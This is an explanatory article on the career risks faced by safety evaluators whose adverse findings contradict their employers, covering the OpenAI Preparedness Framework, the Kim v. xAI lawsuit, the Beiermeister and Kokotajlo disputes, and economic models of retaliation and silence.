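# Career consequences for researchers whose safety evaluations contradict their employer's preferences

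## How a safety finding comes to threaten a career

Companies that make drugs, aircraft, reactors or AI systems employ people to do safety evaluation, the technical assessment of how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. The result often suits everyone. But sometimes the evaluator reaches an adverse finding, a result that counts against what the organisation wants to do, such as launch on a set date. The evaluator's salary, promotion and future reference then depend on people who were hoping for a different result.

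Some employers respond to a safety finding by changing their plans, while others punish the person who reported it. Retaliation is any penalty an employer imposes because someone reported a concern, from exclusion and poor reviews to dismissal. How often it happens matters to evaluators and to anyone who relies on their results, because an evaluator who expects a penalty can write a milder report without anyone outside the organization knowing that a stronger one was possible.

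### From test result to launch

Take an invented evaluator, Nadia, who tests AI models for hacking ability at a large AI company. Suppose her employer follows a procedure like the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards before release. (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting those rules, so what follows describes the version of April 2025.)

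Nadia's team runs automated tests, and for each one the company has set in advance a threshold score above which the model may be dangerous. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for hacking if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and it then needs robust safeguards before release. Three weeks before launch, Nadia's team finds that the model scores above the threshold.

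The finding could already have been weakened before this point, during testing. OpenAI wants its evaluators to use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available supporting software. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testing this way takes staff time and computing power. If a manager gives Nadia two days instead of two weeks, the model will probably score lower, even though the manager hasn't asked her to lie.

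The researcher then writes up her results. She puts the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The final judgement rightly considers all the evidence, including how sound the methods were, since a faulty test can produce a high score. The write-up is also the easiest place to soften a finding. For example, a colleague might suggest adding the word "preliminary", or someone might move the worst result to an appendix.

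The report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can accept the finding and recommend safeguards, or ask for a "deep dive", a slower study that may involve outside experts or laboratory trials. It can also conclude that the model is below the threshold, though OpenAI describes that option for models whose automated scores stayed low. This is another reason researchers may face pressure over the scores. A deep dive may be scientifically necessary, but it delays the finding, and the company's leadership decides whether the launch waits for it.

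The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final go or no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. That person can reject the group's advice or decide without consulting it. The same leadership appoints the group's chair, and its members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees them and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But a finding can fail to reach the people who can act on it even if nobody hides a document. If the committee receives two lines about Nadia's test, it cannot object to what those lines leave out.

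An unwelcome safety finding does not have to harm the researcher's career. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a required safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is the company's own account, but holding back a flagship product is expensive, and an employer that does it has evidently taken someone's safety concerns seriously.

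If the leadership overrules Nadia and she thinks it is wrong, she can report her concern internally, to a manager, a compliance office or the board, or externally, to a regulator, a legislature, the press or the public. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, traced 30 well-known whistleblowers from several industries and found that half first reported inside their organisation, while at least 83% made their last report outside it. People tend to report externally after internal reporting has failed. Some organisations have a formal dissent programme, a written procedure that lets staff record a technical disagreement and have someone outside their chain of command decide it. OpenAI's framework is a little different, in that any employee can raise concerns about violations of the policy or about its implementation, and the company promises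 to investigate noncompliance.

### The range of penalties

The table is ordered roughly from mildest to most severe. The order is debatable, particularly in the middle, where losing a computing budget can harm a researcher more than a mediocre review.

| Penalty | What happens to Nadia | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from meetings | She drops off the invitation list for launch reviews | Almost none, beyond old calendar entries |
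| Loss of staff or computing resources | Her computing budget goes to another project | A budget entry, with a business reason |
| Blocked publication | The company declines to clear her paper | Perhaps an email that cites confidentiality |
| Poor review | Her manager calls her "difficult" and cuts her bonus | A document in her file, in the manager's words |
| Reassignment | She moves to a product team on the same pay | A dated personnel entry, silent on motive |
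| Dismissal | She loses the job | A dated letter, not always with a reason |
| Loss of equity | She loses shares she was counting on | Contracts and share records |
| Difficulty in being hired again | Applications go unanswered | None that she can see |

The penalties at the two ends of the table, missed invitations and job rejections, are harder to document than the others. Nobody writes a memo about not inviting someone, and a hiring manager who has heard informally that Nadia is trouble will not say so in the rejection letter. Beri and Baker note that the AI industry is relatively tight-knit, which makes it plausible that hiring managers hear such things.

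The steps between a safety finding and harm to a researcher's career leave records, but these rarely settle what happened or why. When the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the company disputed the report and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganisation can remove an inconvenient group or just simplify reporting lines, and the organisation chart looks the same in both cases.

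Researchers can face pressure from colleagues as well as managers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees may censor themselves, especially when a launch or a rise in the company's market value rewards them collectively. If a researcher's colleagues all hold shares, a finding that lowers the share price costs all of them money.

### Disagreement, violation and resignation

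Safety disputes take at least three forms, which leave the employee in very different positions, but news coverage tends to call them all whistleblowing.

The most familiar case is reporting that someone broke the law. Nadia learns, for example, that the company gave a regulator false test results, and she tells the regulator. If her report meets the conditions of a whistleblower statute, it counts as a protected disclosure, and retaliation for it is unlawful. Many such statutes require only reasonable belief, so they protect a reporter who had good grounds but turns out to be wrong. The federal AI whistleblower bill, still pending in early November 2026, would apply the same standard, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

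Nadia resigns in protest because she will not take part in the launch. She may never disclose anything, and because she quit, she ordinarily has no dismissal to contest. Her risks come from what she gives up when she leaves and what the company asks her to sign.

An evaluator and an employer may also simply disagree about the size of a risk. Nadia thinks the model is too dangerous to release, and the chief executive does not. This is the usual situation for a safety evaluator, and evaluators are harder to protect in it than in the other two.

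A safety finding can threaten a career partly because nobody has broken a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) observes that many existing whistleblower protections focus on violations of law, and that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking the law. Nadia is worse off, because under rules like OpenAI's of 2025 the leadership may overrule the advisory group, so a chief executive who hears her finding and launches anyway may not even have breached company policy. Some newer laws and bills cover certain dangers that are not illegal, but only those of a particular kind or size, and Nadia and the chief executive disagree about the size.

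Events will probably not settle the matter either. Suppose Nadia puts the chance of a serious attack using the model at 10% in the first year and her employer puts it at 1%. If the year passes without an attack, an observer who began at even odds between the two estimates should still give Nadia's about a 48% chance of being right, because she expected a quiet year with 90% probability and her employer with 99%. Yet even if her estimate is right, there is a 90% chance that no attack occurs and she spends the following year known for raising a false alarm. Only an attack, which she was trying to prevent, would change the observer's view much, raising the probability that she was right to about 91%.

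An employer has a legitimate interest in assessing an evaluator's judgement, because her findings are her work. It has to be able to tell a good evaluator from a careless one, and it does so through reviews, budgets and promotions, which it can also use to retaliate. A rule that barred any penalty for any adverse finding would protect careless evaluators too.

### What the employment contract adds

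Most people at the large American AI companies work under at-will employment, the default in almost every US state. Either side can end the job at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A researcher fired over a safety finding therefore has to show that the dismissal violated a specific prohibition, not just that it was unfair, and there may be no prohibition that covers a disagreement about risk. The employer usually doesn't have to give a reason at the time of the dismissal, so it can work one out later if the researcher sues.

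The researcher's contract will include a confidentiality agreement, which bars her from disclosing the company's information, including the model's scores on her tests. When she leaves, the company may also ask her to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. That would stop her from saying the launch was reckless, even if she could support that opinion entirely from public sources.

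Equity gives these papers their force. Technology companies commonly pay part of a salary in shares that the employee earns gradually, often over four years. Shares already earned are called vested, and the employee loses the unvested remainder on leaving. If Nadia receives a grant worth $1.6 million that vests evenly over four years, and the company dismisses her after eighteen months, she has earned $600,000 and forfeits $1 million. The forfeiture follows automatically from the dismissal, so no manager has to decide to take the money from her.

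The researcher's $600,000 in vested shares is at risk if the company can cancel them, or stop her from selling them, unless she signs the non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article in favour of stronger protection, describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign, before press coverage made the company back down. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, treats fear of losing equity as a barrier to employees warning the government, and would forbid companies to enforce non-disparagement terms against criticism about risk.

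### Proving motive

Suppose the company dismisses Nadia four months after her finding. She says it was retaliation. The company says her work was poor, or that it was cutting her team anyway, or that she mistreated a colleague. Any of these reasons could be true and still be a pretext if the company would have overlooked the same fault in a more agreeable employee.

Courts use different tests when an employer may have had mixed motives for penalizing an employee. Under a contributing-factor test, the employee need only show that her report played some part in the penalty. Stricter tests require her to show that she would have kept her job if she had not written the report. Under either test, she needs evidence of the employer's motive, which usually comes from timing, a change in tone, and how the employer treated others with similar faults.

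The timing of a dismissal can suggest retaliation for raising safety concerns. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that his supervisor fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leadership, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*. But such timing can also be innocent, and a company can offer another reason for the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

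Statistics would be of limited help in showing why a particular evaluator was dismissed. Suppose a company dismisses 4% of its evaluators in an ordinary year, but 12% of those who have made an adverse finding. About four of every twelve dissenters dismissed would have been dismissed anyway. These rates reflect terribly on the company, but for Nadia, one of the twelve, they mean a probability of about two in three that she lost her job because of the finding. In practice she will not be able to work out even that, because the company keeps the figures to itself and a team of eight evaluators is too small to yield a meaningful rate.

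The calculation also assumes that dissenters otherwise resemble their colleagues, and they may not. Beri and Baker judged that a grudge was among the motives in at least a third of their cases. If so, a good many whistleblowers were at odds with the employer before they reported anything, and the employer had a grievance on file to point to. (The grudge may of course have come from earlier mistreatment, in which case the file is evidence for the other side.)

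Milder penalties add to the risk because they accumulate. For example, a manager annoyed by a finding in March might write a lukewarm review in June, which then becomes the documented reason for dismissal in September. The researcher's best defense is a run of good reviews from before the finding, which a new hire does not have.

The researcher may also be wrong. For example, a bug in her test might have made the model look more capable than it was. The reasonable belief standard is meant to protect honest mistakes, but to show that her belief was reasonable, she needs the test logs, which belong to the company, and experts who can interpret them. Her manager may sincerely think she is a poor scientist, partly because her findings were inconvenient, and may not know whether that opinion came before or after the inconvenience.

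Selection bias is severe in the known cases, meaning that they differ systematically from the cases we cannot see. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases, giving a range because some records were unclear. They drew those cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, all of whom had got their information out, and they have no count of cut computing budgets or lukewarm reviews. Such lists would omit a researcher who agreed to call her finding "preliminary", as well as one whose employer thanked her and moved the launch.

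## Cases from AI companies

Devin Kim, the engineer who lost his job at xAI shortly before a planned safety presentation, sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) sets out his allegations in eighteen pages, an unusually detailed public account of such a dispute. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Public information about the dispute therefore comes almost entirely from Kim's side, and no court had tested his allegations when he filed.

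### Kim's warnings at xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Kim joined in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He says he chose xAI partly for its stance on safety, after asking to speak with co-founder Guodong Zhang and safety adviser Dan Hendrycks about how the company handled risk.

Kim built the software that xAI used to collect training data and compare versions of Grok, its chatbot. Safety evaluation was not his main job for most of his time there. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead its research tools, and he then reported to co-founder Jimmy Ba instead of directly to Musk. Kim says he began to raise safety concerns that same month, and every report he describes was internal.

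| Date | What Kim says he reported | Whom he told |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too little staff and support for safety, after xAI released an image generator | Hendrycks and Ba |
| January 2025 | Grok might give usable guidance on making bombs or bioweapons | Hendrycks, and Ba on this and similar issues |
| Mid-2025 | Early signs that Grok was biased | Ba |
| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger tests for biological risk, and training to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
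| August 2025 | A written report on discrimination in the model | The legal department, Zhang and a safety colleague, with a copy to Ba |
| From August 2025 | A presentation of the same findings | Hendrycks, the safety team, the head of legal and later Musk |
| 12 September 2025 | A progress update | Musk |

The early entries are mostly requests and worries. Every team asks for more people, and a manager can refuse without contradicting anyone's evidence. The August report, however, was a written adverse finding that the current Grok model treated some racial groups worse than others because of how xAI had trained it. Kim had also sent it to the company's lawyers, so xAI could not easily claim later that it had not been told.

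Kim got Paster's approval before starting the bias study with Hendrycks in June 2025. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, he felt he needed it "given the sensitivity of the topic at xAI". If that is accurate, Kim was managing the risk to his career before he had a result. A more cautious engineer might have picked another topic and never produced a finding that could be suppressed.

According to Kim, Ba said that "AI safety is useless" and, in the autumn of 2024, that AI would kill everyone anyway. Kim also says that Ba indicated he was unconcerned when Kim raised the possibility that Grok could help someone make anthrax. These remarks would help show that Ba was hostile to safety work if other witnesses confirm them. But Ba had apparently held these views for about a year before he dismissed Kim in September 2025, so something else must explain the timing.

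### The Grok incident of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express, an Indian newspaper. Kim attributes the posts instead to clumsy instructions that xAI had given Grok to overcome a supposed bias, at a time when Musk wanted it to reject anything he regarded as "woke".

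The episode only partly supports the claim by Kim's lawyers that it "proved Mr. Kim right". He had warned that Grok favoured some racial groups over others and that Ba was resisting guardrails for the next release, and a public display of racial hatred supports that general worry. But by his own account, the immediate cause was a bad attempt to correct a bias, which is a different failure from ignoring one. Kim also says he foresaw the sexual deepfakes that Grok produced after he left, which caused what Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) calls a global uproar. His closest recorded warning, from December 2024, followed the release of the image generator but concerned resources.

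Still, few evaluators see an event bear out their warnings so publicly, and at first it seems to have helped Kim. He moved to the safety team full-time that month, which the company must at least have allowed. He gathered data on catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, continued the bias study and began working on fixes. Two months later, he no longer worked at the company.

### The dismissal

On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Musk on the project. Kim says Musk questioned whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models. Musk told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single scoring guide the company used and that Ba could not.

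On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room and told him that the safety project was "not working out" and that they should "go our separate ways". Kim called Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for the dismissal. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left. A human resources employee then took Kim's laptop, cut off his access and escorted him out. Later that night, according to Kim, Hendrycks called to say that he had argued with Ba again and that Ba kept changing his reason. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no reply.

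Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight argues that Ba acted to silence Kim, citing the demonstration that Kim and Hendrycks had planned for that week. A weakness of this explanation is that dismissing Kim could stop the demonstration and any further work, but could not keep the findings from the company's leaders. The safety team, the head of legal, and Musk had already heard them, and Ba had the written report.

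The facts Kim alleges fit a more personal motive at least as well. His work concerned how xAI tested its models, and Musk had just found that Ba could not answer a basic question about those tests. Kim does not allege that Ba knew what Musk had said to Kim that Friday, though Ba would have remembered Musk's question. Safety evaluations often embarrass a particular manager, because people ask who should have caught a serious flaw. If that was the motive, Kim lost his job because of his safety work even though the company's owner had been willing to hear about it.

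Kim describes a company whose leaders wanted different things, which complicates the idea of an employer's preferences. He says Musk expected safety testing and Ba disregarded Musk. The claim that Musk expected testing calls for some caution, since Kim also blames Musk's dislike of "woke" answers for the instructions that went wrong in July. But if Kim's description is right, having the attention of the company's most powerful person did not protect him from his immediate supervisor.

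### What could confirm or undermine Kim's account

Ba's stated reason, that the project was not working out, can be a legitimate one. Kim's promotion and the popularity of his software show that he was a good engineer, but he had worked full-time on safety for only about two months, and the complaint cites no written reviews of that work. It also gives no figures on the bias, such as the size of the differences between racial groups, and does not describe how he measured them. His August report presumably includes these details. If the case reaches the stage where the two sides exchange documents, that report should help show whether the study was sound.

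The changing reasons could matter more, because courts tend to treat shifting explanations as a sign of pretext. A manager who dismisses someone for a real fault can usually name it and stick to it. Kim's lawyers claim that Ba "made and rescinded a series of false accusations" in the meeting, but they do not list the accusations. Their detailed account of the conversation includes only the remarks about the project and parting ways.

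Hendrycks is the obvious witness, since he heard part of the meeting and, according to Kim, argued with Ba afterwards. He is also executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group that appointed Kim as its president a week before the lawsuit (Center for AI Safety, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). A jury would want to know that the two men now work together, and also that Hendrycks objected on the night of the meeting, if he did, months before they had this connection.

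Kim also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. xAI could have had both motives, but the more money it stood to save, the less retaliation is needed to explain the dismissal. The complaint does not give the value of the shares or when they would have vested. Both are easy to check, and a large block due to vest in late September 2025 would make the equity claim much stronger.

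His lawyers also had to present his warnings as reports of lawbreaking, for example by connecting instructions for weapons to federal weapons law. Kim does not claim to have reported the clearest violation alleged in the complaint. He alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid tests that European Union rules required, until Musk intervened. Kim also says Ba told him he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. If documents confirm this, they would damage Ba's credibility but would not show that Ba punished Kim for objecting.

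The case may end without a finding about motive. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market launch, when a company has good reason to settle to avoid bad publicity, and settlements commonly leave the question of fault open. SpaceX is a defendant because it acquired xAI in February 2026 and took on its liabilities. Ba left xAI the same month and returned to the University of Toronto, according to Financial Express, so neither of the two people at the centre of the dispute still works at xAI.

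### Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI's "adult mode"

Kim's employer gave a reason connected with his work. OpenAI, however, attributed its dismissal of the executive Ryan Beiermeister, which Sayidali and colleagues cite, to her behaviour towards a colleague.

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Beiermeister, the company's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after she had been on leave. *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026) summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, whose sources said that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. She told the newspaper that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated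 to any issue she had raised.

Nobody disputes that she objected, that a colleague accused her or that OpenAI dismissed her. What remains disputed is whether the accusation was true and whether it was the real reason for her dismissal. These questions are separate because OpenAI could have believed a false accusation in good faith or used a true one as a pretext. Landymore, writing for Futurism, calls the affair "shady", but his evidence is the same two opposing statements.

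The timing of the dismissal doesn't reveal much about the reason for it. OpenAI dismissed her after announcing the feature and before its planned launch in the first quarter of 2026. That looks suspicious, but so would dismissing a critic at any other time in the months the company spent preparing the product. Her leave makes the timing even harder to interpret, because an employer may postpone a decision until someone returns, whatever the reason for the decision.

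Beiermeister's personnel file would be much more informative. It would help to know when the colleague first complained, whether he or the investigators had any stake in the launch, and what OpenAI had done about similar accusations against people who had not opposed a product. An employer has to take a discrimination complaint seriously, and it usually keeps the investigation confidential to protect both parties. That confidentiality would also hide a pretext, so her colleagues cannot tell whether there was one.

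Sources told the Journal that a council advising OpenAI on well-being had also asked the company to reconsider the release. If those advisers kept their positions, that would show that OpenAI tolerates some criticism, but it would be weak evidence about her case unless they also depended on the company for their living.

Whether she was a safety evaluator is also debatable. Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination* describes her as one of the company's top safety executives, but her team wrote product policy, and she objected to a decision about what ChatGPT should offer. Such judgements are harder to defend than a test score, because the company may not have set a threshold in advance and then ignored it. Arguing with the chief executive about a product is also part of a head of policy's job, and he can reasonably want someone in the role who shares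 his aims. However, OpenAI did not give that as its reason for firing her, and says her views played no part.

### Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

OpenAI's motive is much easier to infer in its 2024 dispute with Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. A manager who dismisses an evaluator can always give another reason, but the purpose of a contract that bars a former employee from criticising the company is clear from its text.

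Exit agreements can also put pressure on researchers without anyone reacting to a particular finding. Kim's account depends on what one supervisor thought during one week in September, but an exit agreement can apply to every departing employee, including those whose managers liked them and those who have not yet decided whether they have anything to say. Researchers receive it when they would otherwise become free to speak, since a former employee has no salary or promotion to lose.

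Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, whereas Kim says he lost equity that had not yet vested. Most people would find it harder to give up what they have already earned, and they may have planned a house or a career break around the money. A researcher who refuses also gives up something definite for the freedom to make criticisms that may have no effect.

OpenAI backed down after press coverage, which shows that publicity can undo a penalty, at least when the terms look bad once published. But the publicity depended on someone being prepared to lose the money. A colleague who had signed would have promised not to criticise the company, and had an obvious reason to keep quiet about the arrangement too. Kokotajlo's refusal is therefore good evidence of what the agreement could do, but not of how people usually responded to it.

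### Better outcomes

Kim's career is the clearest example of a researcher remaining employable after a dispute over safety. Eight and a half months after xAI dismissed him, the Center for AI Safety created the post of president for him and put him in charge of its research and strategy. In the announcement, Hendrycks praised his experience with advanced AI systems and his ability to explain them to outsiders.

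The appointment shows that some employers in the field value what Kim says got him fired, but not that a rival AI company would have hired him. The Center's director already knew his work and, by Kim's account, had defended him. Kim had also built widely used software and recruited xAI's head of information security, so he had a reputation apart from the dispute. A junior evaluator whose only notable work is a confidential report has no comparable record to show. The new job also does not necessarily make up for the pay and equity Kim claims to have lost, and the announcement does not include his salary.

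OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, described earlier, is a different sort of counterexample. It is good news for anyone whose findings supported holding the model back, but it doesn't show how the evaluators fared afterward. Finding that out would require following them through their next reviews and budget rounds, when the cost of the delay had become clear.

Adverse findings should also be less dangerous to report when a company's leaders want to slow down, because the findings support their plan. But slowing down has its own legal risks. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reports on a proposed class action in which users accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of breaking antitrust law by collaborating to "pace the frontier". Kim's former employer is thus accused both of punishing an employee for urging caution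 and of agreeing with competitors to be too cautious. The users object to coordination, so their suit is no obstacle to a company that independently delays a model because its evaluators found a problem.

### How common such cases are

These disputes show a few ways in which someone who raises a safety concern can lose money or a job. The exit agreement is the best-established example, and Kim's complaint describes another in enough detail for a court to check. However, such cases can't show how often this happens, no matter how many there are. Suppose AI companies penalise ten evaluators in a year and two of them sue. Newspapers would report the same two lawsuits whether evaluators made 20 adverse findings that year, half of which led to a penalty, or 1,000, of which 1% did.

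## Economic models of penalties and silence

The disputes at xAI and OpenAI are largely about what particular managers intended. But an employer can also discourage accurate bad news unintentionally, by trying to reward good work. Several economists have modelled how this happens, and their models also help explain why some protections for people who report problems work better than others.

### How a manager's opinion gets into the report

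*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers a firm that wants a worker to put effort into finding something out. The firm can't observe the effort and has no independent record of the truth, so it judges the worker's report against the manager's own opinion. Two people who look carefully at the same question should reach fairly close answers, so a report far from the manager's view suggests careless work. Paying workers more when they agree with the manager therefore makes them work harder, but it also gives them a reason to agree.

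Suppose Nadia's tests lead her to put the chance of a serious attack at 10%, and her bonus shrinks the further her figure is from her manager's final estimate. If she doesn't know his view, she expects him to reach about 10% too, so she reports 10%. But if he has told her that he would have said 2%, she expects his final estimate to fall somewhere in between, perhaps at 5%, and reports that. Her manager then takes her figure as independent confirmation of his opinion, even though it partly repeats that opinion.

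Incentive pay can lead employees to tell a manager what they think the manager wants to hear, even when nobody has threatened them and the manager sincerely wants their opinion. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, and presumably some effort with it, to keep its workers honest. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, similarly expect firms to tie pay less closely to performance and to allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules, because supervisors' judgement is hard to police. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, show that employees who compete for a prize may also agree too much with preconceived ideas, which would apply to a team of evaluators competing for one promotion.

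Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both effort and honesty. This is a real objection to Prendergast's theory that a firm has to choose between the two, but it is less useful to Nadia because someone has to write the contract in advance. As Prendergast (1999) notes in a later review, it is hard to specify every aspect of a job, so firms commonly fall back on subjective evaluation, such as a manager writing "difficult" in a performance review.

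### Why cancelling a project makes honesty expensive

Reporting bad news can also destroy the evidence that would vindicate the person who reported it. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models a project manager who decides how hard to work, then learns privately how likely the project is to succeed, and reports this to the boss. If the boss prepares for failure without affecting the outcome, honesty costs the firm nothing extra, because the firm can pay a bonus for success and the manager still has no reason to hide the odds.

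If the boss cancels the project, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, so the boss can't tell a hard worker with bad luck from someone who did very little. A large payment for early warning therefore weakens the incentive to work hard, but people won't warn early if the payment is too small. The best contract pays people who warn early more than those whose projects fail without warning, but less than those whose projects succeed.

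The boss should also, if possible, promise to continue some projects that she expects to lose money, because this keeps people working hard. If she cannot make that promise credible, she may do best to stop asking for early warnings. This advice is reasonable for a film studio but would be reckless for a dangerous product, because the model includes only the firm's losses and an attack would harm people outside the firm.

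Nadia's position is slightly different because she tests the model rather than building it. Halting the launch doesn't hide how hard she worked, but it does hide whether her warning was right. It also deprives the people who built the model of the chance to show that their work was good, so they have some reason to resent her even if she has done her job perfectly.

### When reporting is worth the risk

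Suppose the launch is going ahead and Nadia has to decide whether to report her concern to someone who could stop it. A simple way to describe her choice is that she reports if

chance the report changes the decision × value she places on the harm averted > chance of retaliation × loss she would suffer.

Suppose a researcher has $2 million of equity, about as much as Kokotajlo risked, and sees a 30% chance of losing all of it if she speaks up. Her expected loss is $600,000. She thinks her report has a 10% chance of changing the decision, and she would give up $3 million to prevent the harm for certain. That 10% chance is worth only $300,000 to her, so she keeps quiet, even though she cares more about the harm than about her equity.

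The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Term | Starting value | She reports if it is | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the report changes the decision | 10% | Above 20% | A formal dissent programme, or a regulator with the staff to act |
| Value placed on the harm averted | $3 million | Above $6 million | New evidence that the harm would be worse |
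| Chance of retaliation | 30% | Below 15% | Anonymous reporting, or a ban on retaliation that courts enforce |
| Loss suffered | $2 million | Below $1 million | Protection for equity, back pay, or another job |

Partial protections can work together because her expected loss is the chance of retaliation multiplied by the size of the loss. If a law cuts that chance to 20% and a court would restore enough of her equity to reduce the loss to $1.4 million, her expected loss falls to $280,000 and she reports, though neither change alone would have been enough. However, improving one factor can worsen another. A report that is more likely to stop a launch is also more likely to anger the people who wanted it, and if the chances of stopping the launch and of retaliation both double, she still keeps quiet.

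A reward adds to the left side. If Nadia receives it only when the report succeeds, it has to exceed $3 million to change her mind. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting sanction, as American financial regulators do. The sanction would then have to exceed $30 million at the 10% rate, or $10 million at 30%.

Both sides of the inequality seem to matter in practice. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act on the report each appeared in 40–80% of their cases, even though everyone they studied went on to report.

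The answer also depends on when and where Nadia reports. Iwasaki (2025) points out that an outside agency requires stronger proof than a compliance office does, and that this evidence takes time to collect. An early external report therefore has little chance of success, which helps explain why employees often start internally. An early internal report is also risky, because it alerts the employer while Nadia still needs access to the test logs.

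### What a decision-maker can infer from silence

Suppose that 20% of a company's models are unsafe, that evaluators detect 90% of the unsafe ones, and that they never raise false alarms. If every evaluator who detects a danger reports it, then out of 1,000 models:

- 200 are unsafe, and evaluators detect and report 180 of them.
- They miss the other 20, which arrive at the board without a report, along with the 800 safe models.
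- A model without a report is therefore unsafe in 20 cases out of 820, or 2.4%.

Now suppose that only 30% of the evaluators who detect a danger report it. The board receives 54 reports instead of 180. The other 126 detected dangers join the 20 that nobody noticed, so 146 of the 946 models without a report are unsafe, or 15.4%. More generally, if a share *r* of those who detect a danger report it, the chance that an unreported model is unsafe is

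0.2 × (1 − 0.9*r*) / [0.2 × (1 − 0.9*r*) + 0.8].

If nobody reports, the formula gives 20%, which is what the board would have believed if it had never hired evaluators.

The board can adjust for silence only if it knows how many evaluators are keeping quiet. If it wrongly assumes that everyone reports, it will infer from the 54 reports that only 60 of the company's 1,000 models are unsafe, because evaluators catch 90% of unsafe models. It will then put the chance that an unreported model is unsafe at 6 in 946, or about 0.6%. The real figure is about 24 times higher. Penalties for reporting hide particular dangers and also make the company's models look safer than they are.

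### Why acting on every report can backfire

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) explains why a regulator's promise to act on every report can silence people. Its model has a principal, an agent and a monitor, here a regulator, a manager and an evaluator. The regulator wants to intervene if the manager misbehaves, but depends on the evaluator, who knows what the manager has done. The manager can threaten to punish the evaluator if the regulator intervenes.

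If the regulator inspects after every report and at no other time, an inspection proves that the evaluator reported. A manager who threatens to punish reporting also never has to carry out the threat if it works, because the evaluator keeps quiet and no inspectors arrive.

Intimidating evaluators is harder if the regulator also inspects some companies without a report. Suppose evaluators at five out of 100 companies report, and the regulator inspects those five plus a random fifth of the other 95. Only five of the 24 inspections result from reports, so a manager who sees inspectors arrive should put the chance that his evaluator reported at about 21%. If he doesn't punish her, his threat stops being credible. If he does, he will usually be punishing someone who kept quiet, and he loses a trained employee and may face a lawsuit.

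The extra inspections cost money, and most of them will find nothing. They also protect an evaluator only if the evaluator's report is confidential. A company could copy the idea by ordering deep dives on randomly chosen models, whatever their scores, so that a deep dive would not reveal that someone had gone to the board. This would do little for Nadia if her manager had already read her results, because he would know they were hers.

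Waiting for a second reporter is a risky alternative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser with several potential victims. When the punishment is severe, each victim becomes more willing to report if she expects others to do so. The reports then reflect the victims' expectations of each other as well as what happened to them, and can become almost uninformative. One remedy the paper proposes is a milder punishment.

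### Motives, rewards and false reports

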